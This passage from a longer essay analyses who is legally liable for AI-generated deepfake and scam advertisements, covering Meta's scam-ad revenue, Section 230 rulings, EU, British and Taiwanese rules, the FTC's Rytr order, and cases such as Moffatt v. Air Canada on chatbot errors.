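| Web page | The platform, or the company that hosts the page | Reviewers may see a different page |
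| Payment | The bank or card company | The sum is small and the victim approves it |
| Replacement | The platform, by linking new accounts to old ones | The name and the video have changed |

Face matching works for celebrities. Meta compares advertisements with a list of more than 500,000 public figures, and says this more than doubled its detection of fraudulent advertisements in tests (Rijo). But the list may not include a hospital consultant and can't include an invented doctor. *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products* (Pye, 2026) reports that Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, checked the names of doctors in videos selling weight-loss patches and found that nobody with those names worked there. If a video shows no real person, nobody can recognise their own face and complain either.

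### What is known about the losses

Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-linked fraud in 2025, according to FBI figures that Rijo cites. That is about a twentieth of the $16.6 billion in reported losses to all internet crime in 2024. The FTC separately counted $2.1 billion in losses to scams on social media in 2025.

Neither figure shows how much people lost to deepfake advertisements. The FBI's category covers all AI-linked fraud, which can include phone calls with cloned voices and chatbot romance scams, while the FTC's includes scams that used no AI. The two agencies also collect different complaints, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless. People who never realise that the doctor in an advertisement was fake won't mention AI, and someone who spent €40 on useless capsules may not complain at all. Deepfake advertisements therefore account for an unknown share of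 an $893 million total that is itself probably too low.

### What Meta earns and how it replied

Most of what outsiders know about a platform's incentives comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. This category is much wider than deepfakes, since it includes illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

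According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. Suppose the software scores 1,000 advertisers at 90% and the scores are accurate. About 900 of them are fraudulent, and all 1,000 keep advertising at higher prices. Banning them all would punish about 100 honest businesses, which is the best argument for a high threshold. But Meta could instead suspend all 1,000 until they prove who they are, and most of the honest 100 could do that within days.

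The higher prices, which Meta called "penalty bids", deter some scammers and earn Meta more from those who stay. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But the delivery system shows people more of what they click on, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see others.

Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that the documents gave a selective view, that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people give up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company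 ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

Stone also denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to, as one strategy document suggested. The figures in the documents at least show why a company might wait to be forced. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or nearly $8 billion a year on 2024 figures. If Meta had to cover its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain, it could owe as much as $9.3 billion, according to Carrier Management (2025). These are all upper estimates from separate analyses, but they suggest that the expected fines were too small to make universal checks worthwhile, while liability for losses in two markets would cost about as much as introducing checks everywhere.

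### American immunity and the cases testing it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. American courts have long applied it to paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts. A service loses this immunity if it helps to create the unlawful content. Whether platforms do so is now the main question, because they offer advertisers AI tools that write and illustrate advertisements.

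In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent Facebook advertisements, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the claims because Meta's tools allegedly shaped how the advertisements looked and made them more engaging, according to the law firm Finnegan. *Bouck v. Meta* went further, in a case where swindlers had used the name and image of a Bank of America executive to advertise a trading group that promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. Investors say they lost more than $300 million, American Banker reports. According to the decision, covered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), the advertisements led to WhatsApp groups that promoted a Chinese penny stock.

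On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta at that stage of the case. The investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated new text and images to go with the scammers' basic message, and the judge regarded the resulting ads as Meta's own creation. He also rejected Meta's defence that it didn't know about the scam, since "even a cursory look" would have aroused suspicion and Meta had chosen to leave the review to software. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman objects that the judge skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its software has processed.

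In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided on the same day, the same judge ruled for Meta. Two financial advisers had complained that Meta's algorithms spread advertisements using their likenesses. The judge treated the algorithms as neutral tools because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements. A scammer who makes a deepfake doctor with outside software and uploads the video is closer to *Suddeth*. Even a firm rule based on *Bouck* would therefore reach only the advertisements that a platform's own tools helped to make.

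Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that *Bouck* was wrong even about those. They point out that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user is honest, and that its output depends on what the user types. That argument is persuasive for a tool that crops a picture or corrects spelling, but less so for one that adds new promises to a scammer's pitch, because those promises come only from the platform's software.

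Judge Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case on 11 June, under a 1998 law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements about listed securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the lies, the suit was about Meta's false statements in a share sale. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. The 1998 law doesn't cover products such as slimming patches, so a buyer misled by a fake doctor wouldn't face this obstacle. The reasoning in *Bouck* may therefore be more useful in cases about health scams than in cases about share scams.

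Other cases are continuing. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a September class action in which three users allege that Meta helped create, place and target advertisements for fraudulent crypto projects. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes another, from November, which alleges that Meta steered victims of crypto scams towards fake services for recovering their money. The two financial advisers also tried again, but conceded that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp chats. Meta called the concession "fatal" and asked the judge to end the case, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

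Some plaintiffs rely on Meta's own promises instead. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states let users sue for breach of contract over scam advertisements, because that claim depends on Meta's promises, not its role as a publisher. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, the users alleged that Meta had solicited Chinese advertisers while knowing that many broke its rules. Meta replies that its terms promise very little, and in September 2026 it told a court that they don't commit it to the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Judge Seeborg had accepted a similar argument in *Bouck*. A platform can avoid this kind of claim by promising less, which consumers would not want.

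On 10 August the same appeals court ruled that platforms can't appeal a Section 230 defeat until the case ends, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The case was about harmful design, but the rule should also help victims of scam advertisements, because a platform that loses the immunity argument will have to hand over internal documents and may prefer to settle.

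A doctor whose likeness is faked in an advertisement may have a better claim against the platform than the people who bought the product. Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from intellectual property claims, and in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that this exception includes claims under a state's right of publicity. The appeals court that covers California reads the exception more narrowly, so the doctor's chances depend on where the case is heard.

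### The European Union

The Digital Services Act also gives platforms conditional immunity. A platform isn't liable for illegal content it hosts until it knows about it, and must then remove it quickly. Governments can't order platforms to monitor everything. Anyone can report illegal content, and platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved for their expertise. A doctors' association could apply to become one, which would help Hoebeke's colleagues more than asking the public to be careful.

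Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public health. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, invoked this duty over AI-generated doctors on Facebook. It noted that Spain's Supreme Court counted white coats and stethoscopes as part of the deception in cases against people who had posed as doctors. Companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

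Article 35(1)(k) of the Act suggests that platforms reduce these risks by prominently marking deep fakes where they appear and giving users an easy way to label the ones they post. A platform need not adopt every measure listed in Article 35, but it must choose measures that are reasonable and effective for its particular risks. A mark would be a strange choice for a deep fake of Hoebeke selling capsules, because the advertisement is illegal with or without one and the platform should take it down.

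By December 2025 the European Commission had sent Meta a formal request for information about scam advertisements, and a Commission spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance". Such a request is only the start of an inquiry and doesn't mean Meta has broken the Act.

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on a Payment Services Regulation, which does not apply yet. It would make banks refund customers in certain cases, such as when a scammer poses as the customer's own bank. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up, the bank could recover the money from the platform. Very large platforms would also have to check that anyone advertising financial services is authorised to sell them.

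Hoebeke's case falls mostly outside these rules because people who buy the capsules chose to pay the seller, nobody impersonated a bank, and a supplement isn't a financial service. The buyer's best hope is to dispute the card payment. Legislators began with investment and banking fraud, where individual losses are largest, and left health scams largely to the Digital Services Act.

### Britain and Taiwan

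Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes a separate duty on fraudulent advertising. The largest social networks and search engines must use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent paid advertisements, minimize how long any stay up, and remove them quickly once they know about them. The Act defines these advertisements by certain crimes, including fraud by false representation, so an advertisement in which a fake doctor sells a worthless patch would count. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

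The duty binds only services that Ofcom has placed on a public register, and platforms need a code of practice explaining how to comply. A legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, delayed the register, and Ofcom plans to publish the code later still. The duty is therefore unlikely to have much effect before 2027. Meanwhile, British banks have had to refund most victims of payment fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 each. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, while the platform that showed the advertisement pays nothing.

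Taiwan has gone furthest in imposing duties on platforms. Under its 2024 anti-fraud law, large platforms must verify advertisers' identities, state in each advertisement who commissioned and paid for it, and disclose any deepfake or AI-generated person. They must also remove scam advertisements promptly once the authorities notify them. A platform that fails to do so can owe the victims damages jointly with the swindler. Victims seldom find the swindler, so in practice the platform pays. In the Taipei Times test, Meta's system wouldn't let the reporter target advertisements at Taiwan or at Singapore, which also requires verification.

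### What verification has achieved

The only measurement of verification's effect comes from Meta's own tests. Verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the countries that had it, according to a Reuters report quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), so about seven in ten remained even in the best case. An identity check stops people who won't show a document, but not those who borrow someone else's, hire someone to pass the check for them or take over an account that has already passed.

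The advertisements that verification blocked in one country largely went elsewhere. If Meta can't show an unverified advertisement in Taiwan, its system shows it more often in the other countries that the advertiser chose. An internal document from March 2025 described the revenue as "rerouted" and added, "This would go for harm as well." A national rule therefore protects its own residents partly by exposing people abroad to more scams, and the 29% overstates the worldwide effect. This is also a good reason for the EU, with its 450 million people, to adopt a common rule, because more of the blocked advertisements would disappear if there were fewer places left to send them.

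No comparable figure exists for the effect of making platforms share losses. Taiwan introduced liability together with verification, so it would be hard to separate their effects, even in a careful study.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows that a platform can substantially reduce scams and other banned content without a new law. In 2024 Meta's staff estimated that 19% of its revenue from China came from such content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to step up work against scams everywhere.

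### Why labels don't stop swindlers

A duty to label AI content influences advertisers who fear the penalty or care about their reputation. The people who made the deepfake of Hoebeke already risk prosecution for fraud, so a fine for a missing label adds almost no deterrent, and a truthful label would drive away buyers. Science Feedback found that TikTok accounts using AI-generated doctors to give health advice generally didn't label them as AI-generated.

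Platforms can try to add the label themselves, but they have to rely either on marks added by the AI tool, which a swindler can avoid by choosing a tool that doesn't add any, or on detection software. Rijo cites a 2025 study in which none of three commercial detectors reliably distinguished fake footage from genuine footage. Even a labelled deepfake can still do harm. Full Fact found that a deepfake of Hilary Jones was still on Facebook with a notice that fact-checkers had examined it.

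Labelling rules do help platforms remove scam advertisements. A platform that requires advertisers to declare AI-generated content can take down an advertisement with an undeclared AI-generated doctor without having to prove that the capsules don't work. Honest advertisers lose little. The face-cream company's agency, for example, can declare its cloned dermatologist and show the signed consent.

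Because of the implied-truth effect, a public campaign that taught people to look for the "AI" label could make an unlabelled deepfake of Hoebeke more convincing. Hospitals can give patients a better rule that doesn't depend on spotting AI, by telling them that the hospital's doctors do not sell supplements on Facebook.

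## Who answers when an AI-made advertisement misleads

People who buy capsules from a fake Hoebeke can rarely find anyone to sue, but a buyer of the face cream has several possible defendants: the makers of the tools that generated the presenter, the voice and the review, the agency that used those tools, the cosmetics company, and the platform that showed the video. Most of them can argue that someone else made the decision that mattered.

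### The tool maker

The FTC has tried once to hold a company responsible for software that writes reviews. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 uses, from emails to social media advertisements, and one used to be "Testimonial & Review". In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), the complaint alleged that the tool wrote unlimited detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Rytr settled, so no court tested the case. The final order of 16 December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

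Ferguson became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and to seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, the day it sent its warning letters about fake reviews, the FTC set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. The commission then had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

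The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the agency and the courts have held a supplier liable for its customers' deception:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and the sellers use it on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

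Ferguson and Meador concluded that the Rytr complaint fitted none of them. It didn't allege that Rytr had made deceptive material itself, or that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. The tool also had an honest use, since a real customer could edit its draft. The complaint alleged that some subscribers generated reviews in bulk, but not that Rytr knew, or should have known, what they did with them. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the theory would also condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers" or any other tool that a liar might use.

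The unfairness charge failed for a similar reason. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The 2024 complaint asserted that the review tool had almost no legitimate use. The two commissioners found no evidence of injury in the complaint and counted the tool's speed and ease as a benefit.

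There is still a good case for the original order. A pencil adds nothing to what its user writes, but a tool that turns minimal input into a detailed review adds details of its own. Someone who types "face cream, five stars" might get a review that describes dry skin, two weeks of use and softer lines around the eyes. If the user supplied none of this, the software made up the experience, which the law forbids in a review. No customer has thousands of purchases to describe, so an account that generates thousands of reviews also gives the tool's maker some reason to know what they are for.

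The FTC's 2024 majority was probably right about how people used the tool, but Ferguson and Meador were right that the complaint didn't show it. Investigators could have looked for Rytr's sentences on review sites. The remedy was also a poor fit. Banning one feature of one product would have protected few shoppers, because any general chatbot will write a review on request. The FTC could have preserved honest use by requiring Rytr not to add facts the user hadn't entered and to question accounts that produced reviews in bulk.

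Setting the order aside created no court precedent, so a later commission could revive the theory. Hogan Lovells expects that state regulators may take on more of this work. The FTC can still act against AI companies that lie about their own products. The Consumer Review Rule's ban on selling fake reviews might give the FTC another way to act against a tool maker, but the commissioners didn't discuss it.

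In the EU, the tool maker has to mark its output as AI-made but doesn't have to check whether an advertisement made with the tool is true. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on an advertised product that doesn't work.

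### The agency and the advertiser

Under the AI Act, whoever has authority over the use of an AI system must label the deep fakes made with it. According to the European Commission, having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and doesn't require technical control of it. An agency that generates the face-cream presenter has that authority, but a cosmetics company that commissions the video without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI does not.

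In May, the law firm Heuking (2026) described it as unclear how the duty applied to a company that only used an outside agency's AI output. The Commission has since settled that question, but only for the simplest case, and many clients do more than commission the work.

IAB Austria, the country's online advertising association, and the law firm act legal Austria published a guide on 16 September. Rijo's *Agencies, not clients, usually carry AI label duty, IAB Austria guide says* (2026) reports their conclusion that the agency operating the AI tool is normally responsible, but that a brand can also become a deployer if it picks the tool or writes the prompts. Lewis Silkin's *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026) suggests that a client could be a deployer even when the agency chooses the tools, if the client approves which uses of AI are allowed,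 restricts the content and signs off the final version. Compliance would then very likely be a joint responsibility. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* warns that neither side can pass the responsibility to the other.

So the wording of the brief can decide who is liable:

| What the cosmetics company tells its agency | Who probably has to label the presenter |
|---|---|
| "Make us a thirty-second video" | The agency |
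| "Use AI if you like, but no invented customers, and show us the final cut" | The agency; on Lewis Silkin's reading, perhaps the company too |
| "Generate a woman of about 45 with this tool" | Both |

The middle row shows an awkward result, in which a company that tries to prevent a fake testimonial takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't care how its agency works. An authority could avoid this by treating a client's restrictions differently from its instructions, since forbidding invented customers is hardly a decision to deploy a deep fake. Until one does, a cautious legal department may advise the marketing team to ask fewer questions, contrary to the law's purpose.

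The Austrian guide recommends settling the details in the contract, including who decides whether a label is needed, who adds it and who pays if it is missing. Many companies apparently haven't done so. In webinar slides published by Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, Gorzala (2026) imagines a company saying that its agency handles labelling, and asks whether the contract says so. A contract can move the cost of a fine from one firm to the other, but it can't change whom the authority fines. The parties should also keep a record of the advertisement as viewers saw it. *Kennzeichnungspflicht bei KI* (Schmoller-Schmidbauer, 2026) quotes an Austrian advertising trade body that considers it unsettled who must prove correct labelling.

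The guide is stricter than the Commission about older material. In its interpretation, an AI-made advertisement from before 2 August loses its exemption if a company publishes or serves it again after that date. Software serves an online advertisement anew to each viewer, so read literally, the guide would require a label even on a campaign that kept running. The Commission exempts deep fakes generated before that date without that condition. Neither text is binding, but the Commission's will carry more weight with authorities.

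#### Why consumer law still reaches the advertiser

Under consumer law, the cosmetics company answers for the video's claims because it is selling the cream, regardless of who operated the software. Showing that it trusted its advertising agency is no defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusively its own after the hotels had promised this in their contracts, but the hotels broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that the brochure could be a misleading practice even if the travel agency had taken every care. By the same reasoning, a written assurance from the advertising agency that the close-up is a real photograph wouldn't make the picture lawful.

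American law gives a similar result, since the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It can also pursue an agency that took part in creating the advertisement and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. An agency that altered the wrinkles itself would find it hard to deny that it knew.

The AI Act's labelling duty can also affect the advertiser indirectly. Rijo notes that Austrian competition law exposes companies to a second legal risk besides the Act. In Germany, competitors and certain associations can sue over a missing label, as the advertising federation ZAW (2026) notes. German law also lets them seek a court order against a business for what its agents do, and courts have treated advertising agencies as agents. A court could therefore stop the cosmetics company's campaign over a missing label that only the agency had a duty to add.

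The EU may change who is responsible for influencer advertising. The European Commission has proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would address personalised advertising and influencer marketing, among other things. According to medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), IAB Austria wants responsibility for influencer content to rest with whoever has editorial control over it. Under that rule, the studio that runs an AI influencer's account could be responsible for a post, while the brand that pays for it would be responsible only if it approved the content.

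### The platform and the publisher

A platform or broadcaster that only passes on other people's content isn't a deployer under the AI Act, because it had no say in how they used AI. The European Commission points out that these companies still have duties under the Digital Services Act and other laws. Labeling someone else's deep fake doesn't make a company a deployer, so a broadcaster that does this as a precaution takes on no liability under the AI Act.

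New York's synthetic performer law explicitly protects distributors. PPC Land (2026) lists newspapers, magazines, television, streaming services, cable systems, billboards and transit advertising among the media that aren't liable for carrying an advertisement that breaks the law. A separate clause preserves Section 230, the federal immunity that has also protected platforms in many cases over scam advertisements. EMARKETER's *New York laws cracking down on AI in ads are here* (2026) explains that liability stays with the advertiser or the creator.

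A local newspaper can't investigate how every advertiser made its pictures, so some protection is fair. But the New York law protects a distributor even when it knows that a presenter is synthetic. If the agency declares this by ticking a box on a platform, and the platform displays no label, the platform has no obligation under this law, even though it has the information and the means to act on it. India, by contrast, requires its largest platforms to check declarations and add labels. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled content through can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

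Distributors can also alter advertisements, and publishers that personalise them can become deployers under the Austrian guide. PPC Land points out that Google's automatic image enhancements may crop out the agency's label. The agency would have obeyed the law when it uploaded the file, but viewers would see an unlabelled deep fake. The European Commission's advice to protect labels through contracts doesn't help a small agency, which can't negotiate terms with Google. The agency can still switch off the enhancement or check a preview, and an authority would probably blame an agency that did neither. If the agency took those steps and the label still disappeared, it is unclear who broke the Act.

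### The chatbot

Suppose the cosmetics company adds a chatbot to its shop. A customer asks whether the cream is safe to use with a prescription acne drug, and the chatbot wrongly answers that it is. Nobody at the company wrote or approved that answer.

The best-known ruling on this problem is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia that handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds after the journey. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused him the reduction.

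Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on the answer. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse Air Canada, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

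The ruling doesn't bind courts, even in British Columbia, but its reasoning is persuasive. A company that chooses to replace an employee with software saves the wages, so it should bear the cost of the software's mistakes, as it would the employee's. Other businesses have accepted this responsibility without a lawsuit. In April 2025 an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told customers that a subscription worked on only one device. The company had no such policy, and a co-founder apologised publicly.

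Warning customers that a chatbot makes mistakes might make it less reasonable for them to rely on a surprising answer, such as a promise of free cream for life. The warning would do much less for a confident answer about safety, because the company put the chatbot there to answer such questions. In the EU and the United States, that answer would also be a claim about the product, so the ordinary rules on misleading claims and evidence would apply. The cosmetics company would be wise to have the chatbot answer safety questions only from text that a qualified person has approved, and otherwise refer the customer to a pharmacist.

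Proof is harder. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. Most customers don't take one, and the company holds the only other record.

The AI Act separately requires the chatbot's provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. PPC Land's *Dutch trade body maps 4 AI disclosure triggers for ad agencies* (2026) reports that when an agency installs an existing chatbot for a client, guidance from VIA Nederland, the Dutch advertising association, leaves the question of which firm owes that notice to a separate analysis. The European Commission says the duty stays with the provider whoever uses the system, and a company that has a chatbot developed and puts it into service under its own name is itself a provider. If the cosmetics company commissions a chatbot and names it after the cream, the company probably owes the notice.

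### What a missing label costs

New York's fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one are far below the EU's maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the EU maximum is the lower of the two, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €60,000.

An advertiser might compare these fines with the profit it would lose by adding a label. Suppose the face-cream video would get 10,000 clicks in New York, each worth $1 in profit, and a label would reduce clicks by 31.5%, the drop that the New York University study found relative to unlabelled human-made advertisements. The company would lose 3,150 clicks, or $3,150 in profit. That is more than three times the first fine, so the company would earn more by leaving the label off even if the state were certain to catch it.

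The comparison is hardly better for a repeat offender, because detection is far from certain. If the company had a 10% chance of getting caught, a $5,000 fine would cost it $500 on average. The fine would have to be $31,500 for its average cost to match the value of the lost clicks.

The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the agency made ten versions of the video and each counted separately, the fines would come to $46,000. The incentive to omit a label also depends on the label reducing clicks, and several experiments found little or no effect. An honest company may not make this calculation, or may care more about its reputation than about $3,150.

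The EU's higher maximum fine gives a firm more reason to comply. With the same figures in euros, a chance above about 5% of receiving the maximum fine would outweigh the lost clicks for the small agency. For a cosmetics company with a turnover of €1 billion, whose maximum is €30 million, a chance of about one in 10,000 would be enough. Actual fines will usually be much lower, and authorities have to take a small firm's economic viability into account.

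The agency is usually the deployer under EU law and so risks the fine, while the client gets the sales and loses out if a label reduces clicks. A client that faces no fine has reason to ask its agency for a smaller label or none, and an agency that wants to keep the account has reason to agree. A contract that makes the client pay any fine resulting from its refusal of a label would correct this.

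### Who enforces the rules

New York's attorney general will most likely enforce the synthetic performer law. PPC Land found no public enforcement action in the law's first six weeks. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust will focus at first on large companies that develop advanced AI, so advertisers can expect little attention from it.

National market surveillance authorities oversee most labels in the EU, but the AI Office has opened three complaint routes of its own. It supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and it can act over a missing deep-fake label only if that company also used the system to make the deep fake. It could therefore act if a big AI company ran an unlabelled advertisement made with its own generator, but not against the face-cream agency.

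Germany has given the job for advertising to its state media authorities, according to ZAW. These authorities already police the labelling of paid influencer posts, so they know the industry. The lower house of the German parliament passed the law for this on 11 June, but the legislative process was still unfinished when the EU duty began.

Austria is further behind. Kreativwirtschaft Austria, which supports the country's creative businesses, said in its guidance that Austria hadn't yet decided which authority would enforce the Act. PPC Land's *Austria's influencer marketing gets its first rulebook and the industry wrote it* reports that budget cuts have already limited what the Austrian data protection authority can do, and predicts that industry codes will matter more as a result. Codes can fill some of the gap, but a self-regulatory body can't fine anyone or order a company to pay the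 dermatologist.

In the United States, the FTC can seek far higher penalties for fake reviews than New York can impose for missing labels. But the FTC covers nearly the whole economy, and three of its five seats were empty when it set aside the Rytr order. It still pursues fake reviews, as in its cases against TruHeight and Growth Cave, but a cosmetics company with one invented customer would be an unlikely target.

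Competitors may be the most active enforcers where the law lets them sue, as it does in Germany. They watch each other's advertisements closely, know what the products can do and profit when a rival has to stop a campaign. But a company that uses synthetic presenters itself has a reason not to sue, because it may not want a court to examine the practice.

### The face-cream advertisement, wrong by wrong

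The table includes the chatbot and a version of the video that software rewrites for each viewer. It assumes the dermatologist never agreed to the cloned voice.

| The wrong | Who answers | Under what rule | Where nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The presenter has no label | EU: the agency, and the company if it helped decide how to use AI. New York: the company | AI Act, Article 50(4); New York's synthetic performer law | New York, if the company didn't know that she was synthetic and the law doesn't cover the agency |
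| The presenter says that the cream softened her own lines | The company; in the US, also the agency if it should have known | Section 5 of the FTC Act; EU and UK consumer law | The maker of the video tool has no duty to check her script |
| The close-up exaggerates the cream's effect | The company for the claim; the agency for the missing EU label | Consumer law; AI Act, Article 50(4) | The maker of the image tool may have to mark the picture as AI-made, but not to check its accuracy |
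| The dermatologist's voice is a clone | The company and the agency | New York's Civil Rights Law; GDPR | The maker of the voice tool, unless a law such as Tennessee's applies |
| The five-star review is invented | The company, and the agency that created it | Consumer Review Rule; the EU's and UK's lists of banned practices | The maker of the text tool, unless it had reason to know about the fakes |
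| The chatbot gives false safety advice | The company | Negligent misrepresentation; consumer law | Wherever the customer kept no record and the company deleted its own |
| The platform crops out the agency's label | Probably the agency | AI Act, Article 50(4) and (5) | Where the agency took reasonable steps and couldn't have foreseen the crop |
| The script uses a private guess about the viewer | The company and the platform | GDPR; for platforms, also the Digital Services Act | In practice, wherever the guess existed only in a deleted prompt |
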